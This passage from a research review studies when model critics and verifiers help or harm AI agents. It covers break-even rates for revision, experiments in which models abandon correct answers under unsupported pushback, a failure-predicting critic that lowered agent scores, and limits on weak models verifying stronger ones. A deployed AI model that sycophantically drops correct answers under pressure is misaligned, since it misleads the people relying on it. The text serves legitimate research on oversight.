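*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if r and d stay constant over repeated rounds of revision, the score converges to the break-even point, r/(r + d). With the rates above, an actor that starts at 60% rises to 69% after one round, while one that starts at 95% falls to about 92%. Both approach 85.7% with further rounds. Over five rounds of self-correction, the scores of eight models followed the predicted curves closely. The rates may not always stay constant, though.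 *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds, which would lower the score they converge to.

### Why the rates change with the actor

A stronger actor may ignore bad advice, which lowers the disruption rate. Its remaining errors may also be harder to see, which lowers the recovery rate. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it doesn't move if both halve. If that point lies between 80% and 90% accuracy, critique that helped an actor at 80% would lower its accuracy once it reached 90%.

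Some evidence supports both changes. In an experiment described below, larger Qwen models gave up fewer right answers when given an argument for a wrong one. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, fixed only 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. The most accurate model's rate is the least certain because it made the fewest errors.

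Reitich measured how often a stronger and a weaker model repaired wrong answers and lost right ones on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solution, not a critique. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone. With Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of its 419 right ones, so its score fell to 67.4%. Mistral scored 34.6% alone and 85.2% with Llama's solutions, repairing 263 wrong answers and losing only 10 right ones.

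The effect of the weaker model's help depended on the actor's starting score. The same rates of repair and breakage that lowered Llama's score by 16 points would have added 16 points for an actor starting from Mistral's score.

### How often actors give up right answers

The disruption rate from wrongful objections is roughly the share of correct answers the critic objects to, multiplied by how often the actor gives in. Several recent experiments measure how often actors give in.

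*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exam-style questions in 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, it read a ten-sentence argument for a wrong option, written by another model, and answered again. GPT-5.1 gave up 15.5% of its right answers, Llama-3.3-70B 83.3% and Llama-3.1-8B 99.0%. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in these rates, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. When Qwen3.5 models read their own arguments for wrong options, the 4B model gave up 64.3% of its right answers, the 9B 39.3% and the 35B 17.5%. Size was a poor guide across families, since the 70B Llama gave in far more often than the 9B Qwen.

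These rates don't translate directly into disruption rates. The researchers instructed the models to argue for wrong answers, whereas a real critic would object to only some correct answers. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them easier to sway.

*S²R* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rejected 13% of its own correct answers to competition mathematics problems when it checked them by solving the problem again, and 23% when it only tried to confirm the answer. If an actor gave in to such objections as often as GPT-5.1 did to the written arguments, the disruption rates would be 2.0% and 3.5%. An actor that was already right 95% of the time would then need recovery rates above 37% and 67%, respectively, to become more accurate. These are rough estimates because they combine figures from different tasks.

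Debate between models can break more correct answers than it repairs, even when no model is told to argue for a wrong answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again, then compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the discussion. Two Llama-3.1-8B models with one weaker Mistral-7B lost 7 to 8 points on each of three benchmarks. Three copies of Llama lost 3 to 4 points, so a large part of the loss occurred even without a weaker model. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini with one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

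The wording of an objection also affects whether a model abandons a correct answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but none after a critique of its reasoning that did not suggest the answer was wrong, though twenty answers are too few for a precise rate. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models and found that those most easily moved by a flat contradiction were not generally those most easily moved by a challenge that asserted nothing. Developers therefore need to test an actor with the kind of objection its critic will make.

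Pushback without evidence can make even weak actors less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applied the same pushback, such as an appeal to authority or emotion, to two models' right and wrong answers. The models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback improves accuracy only when the actor is initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

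### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues reported what happens when a critic that predicts failure well can interrupt an agent. Their critic, the 0.6B model described earlier, outputs only a risk of failure. They fine-tuned it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. The runs came from the benchmarks HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, and GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research.

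The critic's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks failing runs as riskier than successful ones, is 0.94, based on 1,372 steps but only 21 tasks. The score doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold will cause or how an agent will react to them.

The actors were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, all much larger than the critic. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the last action or appended a warning, up to three times in a run of 15 actions. The researchers tried both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely. The table shows the best and worst of these four variants.

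| Benchmark | Actor | Alone (%) | With critic, best (%) | With critic, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
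| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost 26 points even with the best variant, while GLM lost between 0 and 4. Qwen's score fell with every variant, although the critic predicted its failures best (AUROC 0.98).

An accurate critic can still interrupt too often, as it did in one set of 100 HotPotQA runs. Qwen solved 58 of the questions alone. With the critic, the system intervened at least three times on each of 78 questions, including at least 36 that Qwen had solved alone. Qwen lost 11 of its right answers and gained 7 new ones. At those rates, the critic would help only if Qwen solved fewer than 47% of the questions alone, well below its actual 58%.

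All the breakages the researchers traced came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but an alarm led it to search instead of answering. The search triggered more alarms, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

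Vasudev and colleagues partly attribute the difference between GLM and MiniMax to calibration, which reduced alarms by 71% for GLM and only 3% for MiniMax. But with raw probabilities, GLM received nearly as many alarms per task as MiniMax (2.50 and 2.78), and its HotPotQA score under the undo variant was still 70.3%. The main difference therefore seems to be how the two models reacted to the alarms, and it is not known why they reacted differently.

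The critic's accuracy made little difference. Qwen scored 57.0% on HotPotQA with no alarms, 51.0% with the critic's alarms, and 49.0% with alarms raised at random steps at the same overall rate. Even an alarm about a real error can be unnecessary, because agents correct some errors themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and later returned to the airline's site.

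A bare warning contains less information than a critique, so Vasudev and colleagues also had the actor's own model write a message tailored to the task and the suspect action. Compared with the standard warning, this raised Qwen's HotPotQA score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Their template told the agent to stop and try a different approach, which may have pushed it to abandon good answers. Specific advice from a stronger critic might have worked better, but they did not test this.

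The agents usually failed on ALFWorld, so there was little correct work to break. Appending a warning raised Qwen's score by 2.8 points, or 17 more successes in 606 attempts. The reported p-value is 0.014. If that is uncorrected, like the p-values in the paper's tables, correcting for the four variants raises it to about 0.056. The gains for the other two actors were too small to distinguish from chance.

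The published counts of repairs and breakages don't match the scores. The counts give MiniMax a disruption rate of 35% over HotPotQA and GAIA, but a score can fall from 64% to 38% only if at least 41% of the successes become failures. The collapse is clear from the scores, but the estimated rates are less reliable.

### What a 50-task pilot can show

To avoid such losses, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small pilot. A developer runs about 50 tasks with and without the critic, estimates r and d, and uses the critic only if the actor's success rate is safely below the break-even point.

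In a pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 10.7% of the time, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. At those rates, critique produces a net gain only if the success rate without it is below about 18%. Qwen's success rate was below that, so a gain was expected, and there was one in the full evaluation.

The prediction was less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, in which critique broke 9 of 16 successes and repaired 16 of 134 failures. If these counts are right, the 95% confidence interval is 33% to 77% for the disruption rate, about 10% to 28% for the break-even point, and −2 to +11 points for the pilot's net gain of 4.7 points. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

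A pilot of 50 tasks with one run each is also too small to detect modest effects on a strong actor. In the earlier example with an 80% success rate, a critic would on average repair 3 failures and break 2 successes, for an estimated gain of 2 points with an interval from about −7 to +11. An 80% chance of detecting a gain that small would require about 2,000 tasks. The pilot's most important use is to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, and 50 tasks are usually enough for that.

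Because results vary by chance between runs, even a critic that did nothing would seem to repair some tasks and break about as many. The estimated break-even point would then be close to the actor's own success rate, and the critic would look like one that just breaks even.

Developers can check for this by including a second run without the critic. On HotPotQA, always picking the better of two Qwen runs would have raised the score from 57% to 68%. If both runs were unassisted, the second run solved about 26% of the questions that the first had failed. Intervention solved only about 18%, even when the researchers counted only runs that would otherwise have failed.

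### Four ways to reduce the harm

**Calling the critic only when the actor is unsure** gives it tasks with a higher proportion of failures to repair. Suppose an actor gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and 8 of its 10 errors are among the 20 tasks where it is least sure. With the earlier rates of 30% for repairs and 5% for breaks, critiquing all 100 tasks loses 1.5 points, while critiquing only those 20 gains 1.8. The critic doesn't need to be stronger than the actor, but the actor's uncertainty has to predict its errors well. The other two errors, which the actor made with confidence, never reach the critic, so a stronger critic wouldn't help with them.

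Park and colleagues estimate the benefit of calling the critic without accounting for the harm that bad advice can do. If e is the chance that the actor is wrong, and r and d are the single-step repair and disruption rates, a rule that includes harm would call the critic when e·r − (1 − e)·d exceeds the cost of the call, measured in the same units. The system would then need stronger signs of doubt before calling a more disruptive critic.

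A gate can allow interventions based on timing instead of uncertainty, but the best timing depends on the task. On HotPotQA, restricting Vasudev and colleagues' system to interventions after step 5 raised Qwen's score from 51.0% to 53.0%, still below its score without intervention. On ALFWorld, late interventions that undid actions lowered Qwen's success rate to 4.3%, from 5.8% without intervention.

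**Letting the actor reject advice** suits a strong actor with a weaker critic, because the actor has to recognise when the critic is wrong, and weak actors may not be able to. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected a group's wrong consensus 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Training an actor to resist pushback can also make it ignore good advice. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model keeps right answers under unsupported pushback and whether it corrects wrong ones when shown evidence. When the critic is much stronger than the actor, rejecting its advice is more likely to block repairs than to prevent damage.

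**Keeping the first draft unless a check favours the revision.** When a program's tests can determine whether the draft or the revision is better, neither the actor nor the critic has to judge. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, also concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available. A harmful change can still pass tests that cover only part of the task. Without a reliable test, another model has to choose between the versions, and it must be good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

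Such a judge can protect the first draft partly because it is listed first. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers by Llama 3.2 to each of 200 school mathematics problems. With the original answer listed first, the judge replaced a right original with a wrong answer an estimated 1.7% of the time. Shuffling the order raised this to 8.4%, so the judge's bias toward the first answer listed accounted for much of the protection. Shuffling also raised the recovery rate from 25.5% to 34.9%, because the same bias had protected wrong originals.

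Vasudev and colleagues' critic was also an unreliable judge. On HotPotQA questions where one run had succeeded and another had failed, it picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the critic may have learned to recognise hard questions more than failed runs. That would give it a high AUROC across many questions without helping it choose between two runs on the same question.

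A critic can be trained to approve correct work. Xi and colleagues reward the critic directly for correct verdicts, and Xie and colleagues' training roughly halved the share of correct programs that revision broke. This approach can work with a critic weaker than the actor, but only if the critic can recognise correct work that it could not produce itself.

A critic that approves more correct work can also miss more errors. In the S²R test, Llama-3.1-8B approved 87% of right answers and caught 67% of wrong ones when it solved each problem again. When it only tried to confirm the answer, it approved 77% and caught 78%. If an actor gets 95 of 100 tasks right, solving again would avoid about ten objections to correct answers and miss about 0.5 more errors. If the actor gets only 20 right, solving again would avoid two such objections and miss about nine more errors.

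## Whether checking is easier than doing on long agent tasks

Jin and colleagues argue for weak critics on the grounds that criticising is easier than solving, which they tested on single answers to fairly short questions. An agent may take 40 steps or more, and a bad choice at step 4 may cause no visible trouble until the end. A critic then has to follow a long record of another model's work, often without being able to try anything out, and it isn't obvious that this is easier than doing the task.

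### Measuring the gap

Comparing a model's solve rate with its accuracy as a judge is misleading, because a coin toss gets half of its verdicts right and solves nothing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put both abilities in the same unit by measuring how much better a model's answers become after a verifier filters them. Their generator–verifier gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f).

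Here f is the actor, g is the verifier and J is the average score on the task. The verifier gives each answer a score u_g, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. With these weights, the first term is the actor's average score on the answers the verifier accepts. The gap shows how much the verifier's checking can raise the actor's score, whether the verifier is a different model or the actor itself.

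Take one question that the actor gets right in a share s of its attempts. If the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, then

gap = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b) − s.

With s = 40%, a = 90% and b = 30%, the accepted answers are right 67% of the time, so the gap is 27 points. The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b and zero when they are equal, as with a verifier that accepts everything.

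Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions. On school mathematics, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the actor when the other model was held fixed. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap was not always positive. The models' sizes are out of date, but Zhou and colleagues' later finding that strong actors make errors that are harder to see fits this pattern.

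The other two tests show that the gap depends on the task as well as the models. On trivia questions, it was below one point at every model size, presumably because a model has to know a fact to check it. On small Sudoku grids, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Qwen2 models of 7B and below gained almost nothing, even though these grids are quick to check and should have been the best case. A task that is easy to check in principle can still require more careful reasoning than a particular model can manage.

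A positive gap also doesn't guarantee a revision gain. Suppose the verifier described above checks 100 answers, 90 of which are right. It accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. If the same model acts as a critic, it sends 9 right answers and 7 wrong ones back to the actor for revision. Whether revising them helps depends on the break-even condition. Filtering has its own drawback on agent tasks, because it needs several finished runs to choose from.

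### Verdict, location and correction

A critic may detect that a run went wrong without locating the faulty step, or locate the step without identifying what the actor should have done instead. Each judgment is harder to get right by chance than the one before. In a 40-step run with one faulty step, a random verdict on whether the run succeeded is right half the time, a random guess at the faulty step is right one time in 40, and a random guess at the replacement command is almost never right. Correctly identifying the faulty step also establishes that the run went wrong.

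Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to judge, critique and revise outputs as separate tasks. In one example, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The verdict was that the summary had a flaw, the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

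One experiment compared a model's ability to judge answers with its ability to critique them. The model wrote two answers to each question, and one was kept. In one version, the model's own verdicts determined which. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw was kept. On summaries, the verdicts picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin at every model size. The models seemed to detect flaws that they did not put into words.

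That interpretation isn't certain. A model could have learned that answers in a certain writing style tend to be poor, which would improve its verdicts without revealing any particular flaw. The critiques also had an advantage because people threw out the invalid ones, so a critic could suggest a flaw it wasn't sure of at little risk. On six-digit addition and a reading test, using the critiques to pick answers gave better results than using the verdicts, so the order of difficulty is common but not universal.

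Tang and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues used newer models, and their results suggest that the harder step is now turning a correct judgment into advice that an actor can use.

### What there is to check in one coding task

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to let customers download all their past invoices as one spreadsheet. At step 4 of 40, the agent decides to calculate each total from the current price list instead of reading the amount the customer paid. The rest of its code is tidy, and all the tests pass because the test data contains no invoice from before the last price rise.

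| What to check | What the critic needs | Can a small critic do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code runs | A way to run it | Yes, with a terminal; otherwise it can only predict |
| Whether the result meets the request | The request and the finished spreadsheet | Usually, for stated conditions such as "all" and "past" |
| Whether the choice at step 4 was wrong | An understanding of how the company stores prices and payments | Seldom, because it has to redo much of the design work |

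A weak critic is most likely to approve bad work on the last check. To find the fault by reading, the critic has to work out where the totals should come from, which is the decision the actor got wrong. A critic with a terminal can instead export one old invoice and compare the total with the original. A small model can make that comparison easily, but it first has to think of choosing an invoice from before a price change.

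A capability gap is therefore different from an information gap. If a 4B critic exports the old invoice and sees $45 where the customer paid $40, it has evidence that a much stronger critic reading only the transcript lacks. Anthropic's advisor has no tools, so it is also limited to what it is given to read. Yen and colleagues' more helpful critics also owed their advantage to information, because they had the grading criteria. An experiment can show which of two critics is more capable only if both have the same tools and files.

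A critic that has information such as test output still needs the capability to interpret it. The output can show which line the program stopped at, but the cause may be a missing package, a faulty test or the actor's own code, and a weak critic may blame the wrong one.

### False alarms over many steps

The length of a run creates a problem that single answers don't have. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it interrupts a faultless run of 40 steps at least once is

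1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A critic that accepts 95% of good steps therefore interrupts about 87% of perfect runs. To interrupt no more than 10% of them, it can object to at most about 0.26% of good steps, or one in 380.

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is good enough for a critic depends on how reliable the actor is. If the actor makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, 1,000 steps contain 10 mistakes. A critic that catches 80% of them raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. The critic is then less reliable than the actor, which chooses well 99% of the time, even though judging a step may well be easier than choosing it.

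A critic's real errors are unlikely to be independent. A critic that misunderstands a task may object to every step of it and to nothing in other tasks. If it objected to every step in 5% of faultless runs and to none in the rest, its average error rate would still be 5%, but it would interrupt only 5% of the runs. Those runs would probably fail completely if the actor kept accepting the objections.

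If the critic were asked to confirm each alarm and its second opinion were independent of the first, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25% per step, and the critic would interrupt fewer than 10% of faultless 40-step runs. The real improvement would be smaller, because a second reading by the same model often repeats the same misunderstanding. Checking only the finished work also avoids most false alarms, but by then a mistake at step 4 has 36 steps built on it.

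### Choosing among eight actions

A verifier can check steps by choosing among proposed actions instead of flagging errors. In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), the actor was TMAX-9B, a 9B model that other researchers had trained for command-line tasks. It proposed eight actions at every step of such a task, and a verifier picked the one to carry out. The verifier saw the task, the history and the eight proposals, but not the actor's reasoning, and it couldn't run anything before choosing.

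The table shows the share of successful runs on TerminalBench-Lite. The percentages fit 98 tasks with three runs each.

| Proposals per step | Verifier | How it chose | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | 50.00 |
| 8 | The 9B actor model | From the whole list | 51.02 |
| 8 | The 9B actor model | By comparing pairs | 54.76 |
| 8 | Distilled 9B model | By comparing pairs | 57.14 |
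| 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | From the whole list | 68.03 |

The distilled verifier is the same 9B model after fine-tuning on 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. It achieved about 40% of the gain that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved as verifier. This comparison mixes a difference in model with a difference in method, because the distilled model compared pairs while GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the whole list. When the untrained 9B model also chose from the whole list, it scored 17 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, a large difference that comes from the verifier alone.

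The actor had evidently been proposing better actions than those it usually carried out, but the weak verifier often couldn't identify them. The untrained 9B model is by definition as capable as the actor, yet choosing from a list of its own proposals gained it three runs out of 294. On this task, checking was not much easier than doing for a model of that size. Comparing the proposals in pairs helped, but eight proposals make 28 pairs, and the verifier wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 when it chose from a list.

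More proposals don't make up for a poor verifier, and a simple model shows why. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, assume that the true quality of the candidates and the verifier's scores both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ. The expected quality of the candidate with the highest score is then

ρ × E[max of N standard normal draws],

measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected maximum is 1.03 for four draws and 1.42 for eight. Going from four candidates to eight therefore adds 0.08 standard deviations if ρ is 0.2 and 0.32 if ρ is 0.8. In their own tests with language models as judges, the formula's exact predictions were often wrong, although better judges did gain more from extra candidates. Kang and colleagues' results have the same shape. With the whole list in view, going from four proposals to eight added 1.7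 points for the 9B verifier and 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these are differences of only five and ten runs.

Kang and colleagues compared the distilled verifier's choices with GPT-5.6 Sol's on stored runs to find out what the verifier still got wrong. The two picked the same action out of eight in 58% of cases, up from 39% before distillation. Agreement fell from 68% at the start of a run to 54% at steps 17 to 32, so a long history seems to make checking harder. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then identified the disagreements it considered clear mistakes by the distilled verifier and sorted them by cause. In 67% of these, the verifier misjudged either what a command would do or whether it would work in the current environment.

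The verifier could answer many of those questions with a terminal, so part of its problem is missing information. But GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, also without a terminal, which suggests that a capable verifier can predict much of what a weaker one would have to find out by trying. The error analysis is limited because it measures agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody labelled the correct actions.

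Distillation added 2.4 points, or seven runs, over the untrained pairwise verifier on TerminalBench-Lite, but it did not help on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. There, the untrained verifier raised the actor's score from 21.7% to 27.3%, and the distilled one raised it to 26.6%.

Kang and colleagues also tried verifiers that named the better of two actions without giving reasons. At 9B, these did slightly better than verifiers that reasoned first, but at 4B and 27B they did worse. A model can evidently make a useful choice without explaining it, as Saunders and colleagues' results suggested, but an actor that has to revise its work needs the explanation.

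Choosing among actions also differs from criticism because the verifier never has to write a correction. It picks from eight candidates the actor has already written. If all eight are bad, the verifier can't help. If it rejects a good one, the actor still takes another action it proposed, which is likely to do less harm than a warning that makes it drop its plan. The frontier verifier's 18-point gain therefore shows that good judgment about steps is valuable, but not how much the same model would add as a critic.

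### Programs that check finished work

Another way to check an agent is to write a program that accepts or rejects its finished work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write such a program for each task instead of solving it. They then tested the programs on 4,993 hidden examples of valid and invalid work. Some of the invalid examples were designed to fool the checker.

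Writing the checking program can be harder than solving the task. A solver needs only one valid solution, while the program has to accept every valid solution, including those its author never thought of, and reject every invalid one. The table shows both kinds of error, rejecting valid solutions and accepting invalid ones, for eight of the 19 models, all running in the same agent software. A crash or a missing answer counts as an error in either column.

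| Model | Valid work not accepted (%) | Invalid work not rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.3 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.8 | 12.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 78.9 | 10.5 |

All 19 models failed to accept valid work more often than they failed to reject invalid work. The programs did best on tasks that ask for the right function calls, where they failed to accept 21% of valid solutions on average. That average was 60% for software changes and 72% for tasks in simulated services such as a bank or a shop, which are closest to long agent work.

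Most of these errors came from programs that rejected everything, which accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's wrongful rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. About a third of the programs in a separate set by GPT-6 Astra also rejected everything. Such programs look excellent if one counts only the invalid work they catch. This clustering of errors also suggests that, by assuming independence, the 40-step calculation overstates how many runs a critic would interrupt and understates the harm to tasks the critic misunderstands.

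The programs often rejected valid solutions because they enforced a requirement that the agent had made up. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its program treated the query as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. For a shop task, its program identified office items by a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and again rejected all nine valid solutions.

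The agents' own tests didn't reveal these mistakes. Some agents tested only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions. Others never saw their program accept a correct solution, sometimes because they had used up the 20 trial executions allowed per task.

The obvious remedy is to confirm that the program accepts at least one correct solution, but that requires having one. On a task about exchanging goods, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a reliable checking program only when it did the task first. It wrote one program in each of two agent environments. In one, it carried out the exchange to see what the correct result looked like, and its program accepted all nine valid solutions. In the other, it never completed the exchange, and its program accepted none of them. Both programs rejected all eight invalid solutions.

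People also find checking hard. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and discarded 45 because the benchmarks' checks were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the check counted skipped tests as passed.

A critic that reads one solution has an easier job than these programs because it doesn't have to foresee every alternative. It can still make up a requirement, and a deferential actor would then change correct work to meet it. The opposite mistake is also common, since Naik and colleagues' smaller models erred mostly by accepting flawed proofs. The error rates alone don't give the generator–verifier gap, because measuring it also requires each model's solve rate on the same 222 tasks.

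### Judging research proposals

Some early choices can't be checked with any program. A research agent that picks a poor question may spend weeks on careful work of little value, and to prevent this a critic has to object before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

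The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the researchers' choices 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at agent tasks. On 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

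The full test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that models good at long tasks are automatically good at judging which tasks are worth doing.

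### Why a revision gain doesn't prove that a critic can verify

A critic that responds to every meeting plan with "check the times again" can produce a revision gain, because a capable actor will sometimes find its own mistakes. But the comment doesn't help decide which plans to accept, since it is the same for right and wrong ones. In the notation above, a equals b and the gap is zero. Part of the gain that Jin and colleagues measured on IFEval may come from this kind of self-correction.

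Conversely, Vasudev and colleagues' critic was good at ranking failing runs across tasks, but its interventions lowered several agents' scores. Judging work and improving it are separate abilities, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Revision can make a critic's approval less informative. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are correct, 40 have a fault that a weak critic can detect, and 20 have a deeper fault that it can't, like the choice of prices in the invoice example. The critic approves the correct programs and the 20 with deeper faults, and objects to the other 40. If the actor repairs all 40, the share of correct programs doubles from 40% to 80%. The critic now approves all 100 programs, including the 20 that are still wrong. It caught two-thirds of the faulty drafts but catches none of the faulty final versions, because the only remaining faults are ones it can't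 detect.

These numbers are invented, and a critic that can run good tests would catch some of the deeper faults. The problem matters most to a supervisor who relies on a weak critic because no better check exists. The critic may well help a stronger actor produce better work, as Jin and colleagues found. To learn whether it can also tell if that work is correct, the supervisor would have to test it on revised work already known to be right or wrong, and count how much of each it accepts.
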